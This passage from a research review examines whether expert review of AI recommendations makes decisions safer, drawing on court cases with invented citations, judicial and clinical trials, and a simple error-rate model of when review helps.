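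There seems to be no controlled trial that compares clinicians who saw arguments on both sides with clinicians who saw only arguments in favour. The trial by Everett and colleagues came close, since the model's table listed evidence for and against each diagnosis, but the design called for both groups to see the table. Several researchers have built or proposed suitable tools. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents software much like the skin-lesion tool that Miller described. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) sketches a graph in which symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments. The software ranks the options, but the ranking is not meant as a decision. Nobody can tell from these designs alone whether clinicians would make better decisions with the tools.

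The behavioural evidence for two-sided displays comes from experiments like those of Le, Miller and colleagues, in which people who saw evidence for and against several options did better than people who saw a recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes two very similar experiments, possibly the same ones, and reports that participants who received the evidence concentrated on it more than on their own background knowledge. This is probably an improvement for a lay person. But a doctor is involved because of her background knowledge, and if the display draws her attention away from it, she may be less likely to think of a contraindication that the display doesn't list.

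The radiology experiment, which is the closest there is to a test of competing options on practising clinicians, raises the same worry. Radiologists who received the list of five diagnoses repeated a wrong first diagnosis far more often than those in the other groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so people stop searching for others. They cite older research in which people shown diagrams of possible faults underestimated what the diagrams had left out. ArgEval, too, gives doctors a ranked list, with nine treatments.

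But GPT-4's list gave a brief reason for each diagnosis and, as described, no reasons against any of them, so the radiologists had little help in ruling out the first diagnosis. An argument graph would give them more help, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it would have been enough, or whether they would have read only the top line.

Objections can also lead doctors to reject good advice. A model that can write a convincing case for the wrong drug can presumably write one against the right drug. ArgLLMs asks the model for an attacking argument every time, and although the model may decline, it may instead describe a minor side effect in alarming language. Rejecting good advice was the most common mistake in the CORA study, and Le and colleagues' participants ignored good advice slightly more often when they saw evidence instead of a recommendation.

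On this evidence, designers should focus more on what a doctor can do with each argument in the time she has than on how much an argument graph explains. A few arguments that she can verify are better than a full tree of 73 boxes. Each argument should link to the sentence that establishes it, with a warning if the software has found only a passage on the same topic. If an objection would rule out the drug and she can settle it by opening the patient's medication list, it should appear at the top, even if DF-QuAD gives it a modest score.

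It is harder to decide whether to show the verdict as well. Leaving it out gives doctors nothing to defer to, but not all clinicians want it left out. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an interview study about software for time-critical care, some clinicians found a risk level hard to interpret on its own. One imagined seeing "medium risk" and wondering, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Others wanted to be free to ignore a recommendation they thought inaccurate. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) found that the clinicians who got the most out of an AI treatment tool treated its advice as one more piece of evidence. A specialist with an hour for a difficult case might use an argument graph that way, but an emergency doctor will probably look for the recommendation first and may not open a graph without one.

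## How lawyers and judges check machine advice

If a language model cites a court decision, anyone can search a public database and find out within minutes whether the decision exists. Doctors often lack such a check, so claim 5, that experts notice wrong recommendations, ought to be more likely to hold in law than in medicine. Yet lawyers in many countries have filed arguments that rely on invented decisions, and several judges have issued orders with similar errors.

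Legal review is harder in other ways. A scan or biopsy may eventually show that a diagnosis was wrong, but no test will show whether a council treated a homeless applicant fairly, and two competent judges can read the same papers and disagree. Legal errors also tend to surface late, when an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes reads the document and objects. A client who follows bad advice about a contract and never goes to court has no opponent to find the mistake.

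### Counting invented citations

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about documents containing material that an AI system made up, typically a fake citation. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material.

The database held 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 by 16 December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it held 1,455. The latest count, from the blog of the software vendor Vaquill AI (2026), is 2,184 cases on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. Charlotin therefore added about three cases a day between June and December 2025 and about five a day between May and October 2026.

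These figures can't show how often lawyers miss a model's errors, because nobody knows how many filings relied on a model. The database also omits any invented case that both the opponent and the judge failed to notice. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, thinks there may be thousands of those (Los Angeles Times, *How a custody fight over an old dog*, 2026). The growth could reflect more use of AI, more careful checking or more reports to Charlotin. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains it, because better detection would also have turned up many more cases from earlier years. That is a fair point, although few people have a reason to reread the filings in a closed case.

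Many of the cases also have little to do with expert review. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of the American cases by the company LawDistrict, which found that 60% involved people representing themselves. Of 3,609 errors that LawDistrict examined, 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% were misleading descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. The true share of misleading descriptions is probably higher, because a search exposes an invented case at once, but someone has to read a real case to notice that a filing misdescribes it.

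### Two cases in the English High Court

In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two sets of lawyers who had put false citations before a court. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) described what each person who handled the documents had done, which makes the judgment unusually good evidence of how checking fails.

Mr Ayinde had sued Haringey council for not housing him temporarily while it reviewed a decision about his right to accommodation. His barrister, who was still in training, wrote and signed a legal argument that cited five nonexistent cases. The barrister also wrote that the Housing Act requires councils to provide housing during such a review, when under the Act they only "may" do so.

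Both the barrister and the solicitor at the law centre that ran the case should have checked the argument before the barrister signed it. Anyone who read the relevant subsection would have seen the error about the Act. The first invented case was slightly harder to spot, because its reference number belongs to a real judgment about a charity's business rates. Someone who only checked that the number existed would have missed the problem, but opening the judgment would have revealed it immediately.

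The solicitor said that the law centre, an overstretched charity with a heavy caseload, relied on specialist barristers and did not normally check their citations. It had not occurred to him that a barrister would cite cases that didn't exist. The barrister said that nobody had checked her written work during the second half of her training, but her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision.

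The council's solicitor then wrote to say that he could not find the five cases. The law centre asked the barrister for copies several times and never received any. She drafted a reply that dismissed the mistakes as cosmetic, and the law centre's solicitor approved it with minor wording changes. This second failure is more troubling than the first because he had a warning that named the five doubtful citations, and a search would have settled the matter, but he still accepted his colleague's assurance. Such warnings, like the traffic light meant to show doctors where to look in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, help only if the reviewer checks what they flag.

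The court never established that the barrister had used AI. She denied it, but later said she might have relied on AI-written summaries in search results without realising it. Sharp thought she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Whatever the source, the case shows how easily fake cases can get past two people responsible for them.

In the second case, the client, Mr Al-Haroun, was claiming £89.4 million from a bank and did some of the legal research himself, partly with public AI tools. His solicitor used the results in his own witness statement without checking them. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, and many of the rest were misquoted or irrelevant. One of the invented cases was attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application.

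A barrister had also seen the documents. He advised against making the application but, according to the solicitor's side, did not point out that the citations were fake. He may have concentrated on whether the application would succeed, while the solicitor had trusted his client. An assistant to the judge looked up the citations and listed the errors. A reviewer can reach a sound conclusion about a document and still miss that much of it is invented.

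### When a second check is not independent

Opposing lawyers provide a useful extra check, but not a dependable one. The Los Angeles Times describes a Californian custody dispute over a Labrador called Kyra, in which one lawyer filed two invented citations. The opposing firm didn't notice and repeated them in its own documents, including a draft order that a judge then signed. Seeing the citations in both sides' papers might reasonably have made the judge trust them more, although the repetition added no evidence that the cases existed.

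Asking the model to check its own work can fail in the same way. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known American case, lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court demanded copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated. Charlotin records that the judge fined them $5,000 and objected particularly to their defending the citations instead of correcting them.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a similar mistake that a lawyer in Louisiana made in 2026. A law clerk told him that the first draft of a document he had written with the chatbot Claude contained invented quotations. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

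In each of these cases, the second check relied on the first. An argument graph has the same weakness if one model writes an argument, supplies its citation and scores how convincing it is. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.9 beside a citation may think the citation has been verified.

### Two orders withdrawn by American judges

Judges are supposed to catch lawyers' errors, but they also rely on drafts by junior staff. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after the parties' lawyers found mistakes that came from AI.

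Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, explained in a letter to the office that administers the federal courts that a law student working for him had used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by investors in the company CorMedix. This broke a rule that Neals had given his staff only verbally. An early draft went onto the public record on 30 June without his usual review, which includes software for checking citations. Three weeks later, defence lawyers wrote to point out errors in it, including quotations they said were made up.

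Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, described much the same sequence. On 20 July he temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools. One of his law clerks had drafted the order with the help of Perplexity, an AI search tool, and the court published a version that had not been through the standard review. Senator Charles Grassley (2025) pointed out that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law it was blocking, and referred to statements by four people who appear nowhere in the case. Someone familiar with the case could have spotted several of these errors without doing any legal research.

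The law student and the clerk should have checked what the software gave them, and each judge was answerable for the result. Neither letter explains how an unreviewed draft came to be published as a ruling. If the judges' accounts are right, these were failures of office procedure more than of automation bias, because the drafts never reached the reviewers who might have given them too much weight. A filing system that blocked publication until a named person had confirmed every citation might have helped, but a clearer recommendation or an argument graph would not have.

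Judge Neals put his ban on generative AI into writing and strengthened his review process. Judge Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. The printouts are a sensible precaution because staff can't print a nonexistent case from a legal database, but someone still has to read them to check whether the cases support the ruling.

The first order Wingate issued to replace the faulty one also cited a ruling that does not exist, according to Stieber (2026), in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*. If so, another error survived when everyone involved had good reason to be suspicious. A reviewer who corrects the errors an opponent has pointed out may not have looked for others.

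Wingate maintained that the mistakes had not affected his core legal reasoning or his conclusion. The dispute reached a federal appeals court because he had later issued a longer-lasting order against the same law. Brewer's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (2026) reports that one appeal judge asked at the hearing whether the court could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision. In October 2026 the court overturned the later order and sent the case to a different judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes the court's concern that "an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings".

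The appeal judge was asking whether the reasons in a ruling were the ones that had produced it. Researchers ask the same question about language models and call it faithfulness. With an argument graph, anyone could check the faithfulness of a machine's recommendation by recalculating the result without the invented citation. This check could not be applied to a human judge, who doesn't decide by formula and may have adopted the recommendation for her own reasons.

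### What courts now require

English courts require lawyers to check AI research against an authoritative source before they use it to advise a client or argue a case. Sharp listed suitable sources, including the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official law reports and reputable publishers' databases. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI, much as they are responsible for a trainee's work.

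An earlier tribunal had suggested several precautions, such as asking the software not to answer if it was unsure and to point out weaknesses in the case. Sharp did not think that these two reduced the risks materially. Her view bears on argument graphs, which routinely include a model's arguments against its own recommendation. An objection written by the model may be useful, but it doesn't verify a citation and may itself contain an invented one.

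A lawyer who files false material in England may have to pay the other side's costs, and the court will usually refer her to her professional regulator. In the Ayinde case, the barrister and the law centre each had to pay £2,000. A lawyer can be held in contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, only if she knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true; carelessness is not enough.

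In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document vouches that existing law or a serious argument supports it, and judges can impose penalties if that is untrue. Interim guidance issued in July 2025 recommends that judges and their staff verify everything an AI tool produces, avoid delegating decisions to it, and consider whether to disclose that they have used it (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). Some courts have added rules for litigants. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes one that requires litigants to verify in their filings that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited".

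Legal Reader reports that punishments for similar errors still range from a warning to suspension. The rising count suggests that rules alone have not solved the problem. Sharp made the same point about professional guidance, which was already plentiful before her two cases. Requiring overworked lawyers to check also doesn't give them more time to do it.

The duty would also limit how much of a large argument graph a lawyer could use. ArgLLM-App can produce 72 arguments for and against a claim. If each cited one decision, and reading a decision took ten minutes, checking them all would take 12 hours. She could save time by discarding arguments she did not intend to use, but would then need to recalculate the recommendation without them.

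Lawyers, like doctors, therefore need each argument to come with its source. In a tax case that Sharp summarised, a woman who had relied on nine invented decisions asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's cases were real. The tribunal replied that the authority had supplied full copies of the judgments, which were also on public websites. Software that attached the official copy of each decision would meet the same standard.

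### Real decisions that do not support the claim

Specialist legal research tools search a collection of real documents before they answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. This should reduce invented citations, but a tool can still cite a real decision for a statement that the decision does not support.

In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, Varun Magesh and colleagues reported that leading commercial tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in tests. If the errors were independent, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% to 98% chance of getting at least one hallucination. The tools have probably changed since then, so the figures may not describe current versions. The Straits Times reports that Charlotin's data suggest specialist tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots but still make errors, though his database can't be used to calculate an error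 rate for either.

A real citation that doesn't support the argument is in some ways more dangerous than an invented one, because searching for the case name won't reveal the problem. In another tax case summarised by Sharp, a man without a lawyer used AI to prepare his argument. Several of the cases he cited were genuine, but the tribunal found that none of them supported his points.

The physicians who used CORA had a similar difficulty with passages that concerned the right disease but didn't prove the answer. A lawyer may have to work harder, because she has to find the relevant part of a long judgment and decide whether the court's statement was necessary to its decision, whether her client's facts are close enough to those of the case, and whether a later court has changed the law. Software can easily confirm that a decision exists and that a quotation appears in it. Automating those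 two checks is worthwhile because it leaves her more time for the rest.

None of this would reveal a precedent the tool had left out. Omissions accounted for most of the severe errors in the medical tests by Wu and colleagues, and a missing case could be just as damaging in court. Charlotin's database counts material that AI made up, so it can't show how often lawyers lose because a tool omitted something. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant decisions they know of, but a solicitor who relied on the tool may never have heard of the missing one.

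Experts can recognise poor legal reasoning if they read it closely. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a test of language models on the qualifying examination for the Polish tribunal that hears appeals about public contracts. Judges marked the models' written rulings and found missing reasoning, irrelevant provisions and a reference to a provision that does not exist. One comment was that such a ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

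This moderately supports claim 5, since the judges found the errors. But they were marking an examination, where their only task was to find faults. A judge who receives a draft at the end of a long day mainly wants to finish the case, and may not check it as carefully.

### A trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

The largest experiment with judges comes from Pakistan, where about 2.26 million cases are pending and there are fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. One group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in using it. Another received an AI assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received the general training without AI.

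JudgeGPT combines GPT-4 with a database of 128,292 Pakistani rulings and 943 laws. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, the system finds the ten passages most relevant to a judge's question and writes an answer that cites them. Judges used it for legal research and drafting judgments. Their training consisted of six 90-minute lectures over three weeks.

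The assistant and the specific training together raised the number of resolved cases by 6.3%, with no obvious fall in the quality of judgments, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). The Decoder puts the gain at 1,848 cases a year in each district. This is a substantial benefit in a country where litigants wait so long, and it was measured in judges' normal work rather than on invented cases in a laboratory.

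The unchanged average quality is weaker evidence that the judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes. Average quality could stay the same if the assistant improved many judgments slightly but introduced serious errors into a few, if the judges checked every answer, or if they used the assistant mostly for tasks where errors did little harm. The resistance rate used in the medical studies would distinguish between these explanations, but calculating it requires cases where researchers know that the assistant was wrong and the judge was right. Researchers can't establish that with confidence for much of a judge's work.

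### Measuring decisions that have no agreed answer

Researchers can measure how far a draft influences judges without knowing which decision is right. They would give many judges the same case file and randomly attach either a draft that allows the claim or one that dismisses it. Then

draft effect = share who allow the claim after reading a draft that allows it − share who allow it after reading a draft that dismisses it

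In an invented example, 70% of judges who read a favourable draft allow the claim, compared with 40% of those who read an unfavourable one, so the draft effect is 30 percentage points. Adding a third group with no draft would show which draft had moved opinion more. If 60% of that group allowed the claim, the favourable draft raised the rate by 10 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 20.

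Some influence is legitimate, since a good draft may contain an argument the judge overlooked. The researchers should therefore vary the quality of the drafts, for instance by basing some on precedents that don't support their conclusions. Those drafts should influence a careful judge much less. If the draft effect stayed at 30 points, the judges would be following the conclusion without checking the reasons. Asking half of the judges to record a provisional view before seeing the draft would show whether doing so made them less likely to follow it unchecked.

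Consistency is another possible measure, but judges who all followed the same model would become more consistent even if the model was wrong. A better test changes one feature of a case at a time. The decision should change if the feature is legally relevant and stay the same if it isn't. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, tested a language model this way by varying two features of a real war-crimes case. Researchers could do the same with judges who had read a model's recommendation.

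Experiments could usefully vary the advocates' skill, among other features. Suttle and Lillis measured how this skill influenced 20 configurations of language models acting as judges. A study that gave human judges the same material, with and without a model's draft, would show whether the draft made them more or less susceptible to polished argument.

On appeal, a higher court decides whether the judge was wrong, but litigants appeal only some decisions, partly according to what they can afford, and the rulings come late. In Wingate's case, the appeals court ruled 15 months after the faulty order. It criticised both the use of AI and his analysis of constitutional law, so a researcher could not count the reversal as an error caused by AI alone. Reversal rates would be more informative in a randomized trial like the Pakistani one, where judges with and without the assistant hear similar cases,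 although it might take years to collect enough appeals.

Winning is an even worse measure of the quality of a lawyer's work. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file invented citations still win because they were right on the merits. The quality of the reasons therefore needs to be scored separately. Experts who do not know whether AI helped could check whether each authority exists, is quoted accurately, supports the point and is still good law. They would also have to look for important authorities the lawyer left out, which takes longer because they must research the question from scratch.

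These experts should score the reasoning separately from the facts. In the Polish examination, the models averaged 72% for factual correctness but scored below 40% for the accuracy of their legal reasoning. A single mark would have hidden that difference. The experts will also disagree about some of the reasoning, so at least two of them should mark each judgment independently, and the researchers should publish how often they agreed.

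## When human review makes decisions safer

A hospital with diagnostic software can let its doctors decide alone, let the software decide alone, have doctors decide with the software's help, or ask a second doctor to check the first. Claim 6 is that a reviewed recommendation leads to safer decisions than the alternatives. Most studies test only part of this claim, because they compare doctors who have the software with doctors who don't. That comparison can't show whether the doctors' review improves on the software alone.

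In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the model's assessment before making their own scored about 10 points higher than doctors using ordinary resources, but no higher than the model alone. A hospital could publish only the 10-point gain and present it as proof that human oversight works.

Comparing reviewed decisions with those of the model alone is useful even where nobody would let software prescribe unsupervised, because it shows what the review contributes and whether the hospital needs to organise the review differently.

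### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let e be the share of cases in which the model is wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer repairs, and f the share of the model's correct answers that she spoils by changing them. Then

error rate after review = e − e × d + (1 − e) × f

Review lowers the error rate only if the errors it repairs outnumber the answers it spoils:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

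Suppose a model errs in 5% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors but changes 4% of its correct answers to wrong ones. She corrects 5% × 60% = 3.0% of all cases and introduces errors in 95% × 4% = 3.8%. The error rate rises from 5.0% to 5.8%, even though she corrects most of the model's errors, because its correct answers far outnumber its errors.

The same reviewer would have different effects on other models:

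| Model's error rate | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0% | 3.2% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 4.4% |

She breaks even when the model errs in f ÷ (d + f), or 6.25%, of cases. Her review reduces errors if the model errs more often than that and adds errors if it errs less often. A hospital that upgrades to a more accurate model could therefore turn useful reviewers into harmful ones, even if they kept reviewing in the same way. In practice, they would probably overturn fewer recommendations as they learned to trust the new model, which would lower f but could also lower d.

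The condition treats all errors as equally harmful, and its conclusion can reverse when some errors are worse than others. In the 5% example, review does more good than harm if the errors the reviewer corrects are, on average, more than about 1.27 times as harmful as the ones she introduces. For example, she might stop a few fatal drug combinations but sometimes replace a good painkiller with a slightly worse one.

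Hospitals can also choose which cases to review. Suppose 1,000 recommendations include 50 wrong ones, and a screening step picks out 200 recommendations, 40 of them wrong. The same reviewer would fix 24 of those 40 errors and make about 6 correct recommendations wrong, leaving about 32 errors among the 1,000. If she reviewed all 1,000, 58 errors would remain.

To make decisions safer, an argument graph would have to raise d or lower f. Nobody seems to have measured either rate for one.

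### Experts with a model against the model alone

The early trials by Goh and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest because both used GPT-4. In their 2024 trial, access to the model barely changed doctors' diagnostic scores, and the model alone scored much higher. Doctors with the model averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it 565, a difference that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports was not statistically significant. The 2025 trial tested decisions about patient care instead of diagnoses. According to Bokov and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

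Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields, most of which used older kinds of AI. They expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to combine experiments with different scoring. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so the result applies to the kind of review proposed for medicine and law.

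The average conceals a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one group's experiments, which used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
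| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI system. If so, human review of written medical cases is unlikely to help much, because current models often outscore doctors on them. Review is more likely to help when a decision depends on something the model can't observe.

The same three researchers have since built a version of their analysis that covers only generative AI and that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers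 without anyone noticing, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage. Still, two nearly separate sets of studies agree, which makes the basic pattern more credible.

The analyses differ on the effect of explanations, which bears on argument graphs. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when it explained its output, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching gain over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. An explanation may therefore help a doctor use a model without helping her do better than the model would alone. These comparisons are exploratory, because the experiments with explanations also differed in other ways from those without.

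The lung-cancer study described earlier also compared the physicians with general-purpose models from 2026, using the same cases and the same 0-to-100 score. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged between 53 and 74, depending on which model wrote the plan and which one graded it. The physicians had averaged 53 unaided and 66 with the study's specialised system, so the models roughly matched them, though the comparison is loose because the models did not write in the physicians' format.

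### Physicians overseeing Google's diagnostic system

Google's experiments with its medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) come closer to the proposed division of work, in which a model prepares a recommendation and a physician takes responsibility for it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), actors played patients in 60 scenarios. A version of AMIE called g-AMIE interviewed them by text without giving personal medical advice. It then wrote a case note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician could read the whole conversation, edit the note, and either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

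Vedadi and colleagues also had two groups of clinicians do g-AMIE's part of the work, one of early-career physicians and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The study is therefore a rare test of the fourth alternative, a second expert checking the first. The overseeing physicians didn't know who had conducted each interview. The first diagnosis listed was correct in 82% of g-AMIE's cases, 53% of the physicians' and 63% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. On this test, a model with an expert reviewer did better than two experts. But the clinicians worked under unfamiliar rules that suited the software, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the results probably understate how well they can perform.

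However, independent physicians judged that editing improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. When clinicians had written the notes, editing improved the diagnoses in 10 to 12 of the 60 cases. This difference is what we would expect from the condition for useful review, because g-AMIE's notes were better to begin with, so overseers had less to fix and were more likely to change something that was already good.

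The numbers are small, and a lower rating doesn't always mean that a right diagnosis became wrong. Many edits shortened g-AMIE's notes, for instance by cutting the justification for its list of diagnoses, and the raters may have preferred the fuller version. The decline was also smaller for treatment plans. Even so, the study doesn't support the idea that an experienced physician with editing rights will reliably improve a good model's diagnosis.

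AMIE has also interviewed real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults at a Boston practice chatted with it before an urgent appointment. A supervising physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. None needed to, although with only 100 patients the true rate of dangerous conversations could be as high as 3%. The supervisors also corrected errors with the patient afterwards, so AMIE may have made mistakes even though no conversation was stopped.

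The clinicians who then saw the patients had AMIE's transcript and its possible diagnoses, but not its treatment plan. Evaluators who didn't know who had written what found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. The study had no group of patients who saw a clinician without talking to AMIE first, so it can't show whether the arrangement improved care.

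### What happened to patients in Kenya

The largest studies in working clinics come from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training plus an internship, see most of the patients. They use AI Consult, a tool that has GPT-4o read their notes as they write and shows a green, yellow or red light. Officers must acknowledge a red alert, which appears as a pop-up, but they can then ignore the advice.

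This reverses the usual roles. The officer decides first and the model reviews her decision, although she then has to review the model's objection. The condition for useful review still applies if e is the officer's error rate. The studies compare officers with and without the tool, but don't test the model alone.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. The figures imply that officers without it made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. Because errors were so common, a second look had many chances to help. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

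Fewer errors did not clearly benefit patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

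Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. These rates are not directly comparable because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore rules out a large short-term benefit but not a small one.

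Part of the explanation must be that most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. If a third of visits include a diagnostic error and only about 2% of treatments fail, most errors have no visible consequences within two weeks. An average can also hide rare but serious cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She says AI Consult helped her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". One account is not enough to tell how often this happens.

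*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that researchers running such trials can fairly easily attribute a change in a doctor's notes to the software, but that deaths, which matter more, have many other causes. The Kenyan trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Detecting a modest effect on events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients.

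The trial also shows how clinicians handle good advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. Even if those cases included every ignored alert, the officer had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of them. Officers seem to have failed more often by following advice only partly than by ignoring it.

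### What reviewers need to do the job

Reviewers need enough time, information the model lacks, and the competence to use it. They also need the authority to refuse a recommendation without penalty.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. In the Boston study, a physician watched each chat from start to finish, which is thorough but saves no labour. Overseeing g-AMIE's notes took about 40% less time than a full text consultation by a physician, but independent physicians approved of the overseer's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. When they disapproved, it was usually because the overseer had not edited the notes appropriately. The g-AMIE study did not vary the time available, so it can't show whether more time would have helped.

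Badly designed software can waste reviewers' time. Penda's first version of AI Consult required clinicians to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. When the company tested automatic alerts, there were so many that clinicians could begin to ignore them. Because of a fault, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, which could produce a cycle of pop-ups. Penda also found that advice has to arrive early, because an officer found it awkward to go back on a plan once she had explained it to the patient.

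A reviewer's access to information the model lacks matters more than general expertise. The physicians overseeing g-AMIE had its transcript and note but could not examine the patient, and they rarely improved the diagnosis. The Boston clinicians saw the patient, and their plans were more practical and better value, though their familiarity with the clinic may explain this equally well. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests giving doctors the parts that depend on meeting the patient instead of asking them to redo the model's work from the same notes.

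A reviewer's competence also has to be judged relative to the model's. An excellent doctor may still be wrong in most of the cases where she and the model disagree. A hospital could check this by having specialists settle a sample of those disagreements without knowing which side the doctor took.

Reviewers need the authority to reject recommendations, but that authority is not enough to make decisions safer. Penda's officers were free to disregard every alert, and no rewards or sanctions pushed them to comply, yet the expert panel disapproved of most of their responses. None of the trials described here varied what happened to reviewers who refused a recommendation, so the case for protecting them depends on reasoning about incentives. If a doctor must write a justification each time she rejects a recommendation but can accept one with a click, accepting is easier on a busy day. If her manager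 counts rejections as delays, she has another reason to accept. A hospital could reduce this pressure by asking for an equally short reason whether she accepts or rejects.

### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers who rely on software may become worse at spotting its errors. The study most often cited for this is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). At four Polish centres, experienced doctors began using software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. In colonoscopies the centres carried out without the software, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards.

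A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational. The patients who had a colonoscopy without the software may have been different in the later period, or the doctors may have been busier. The software also marked images in real time, which is quite different from giving written reasons, as a language model does. The result makes it a serious possibility that experts who use language models will lose skill, but it does not show how fast or how often this would happen.

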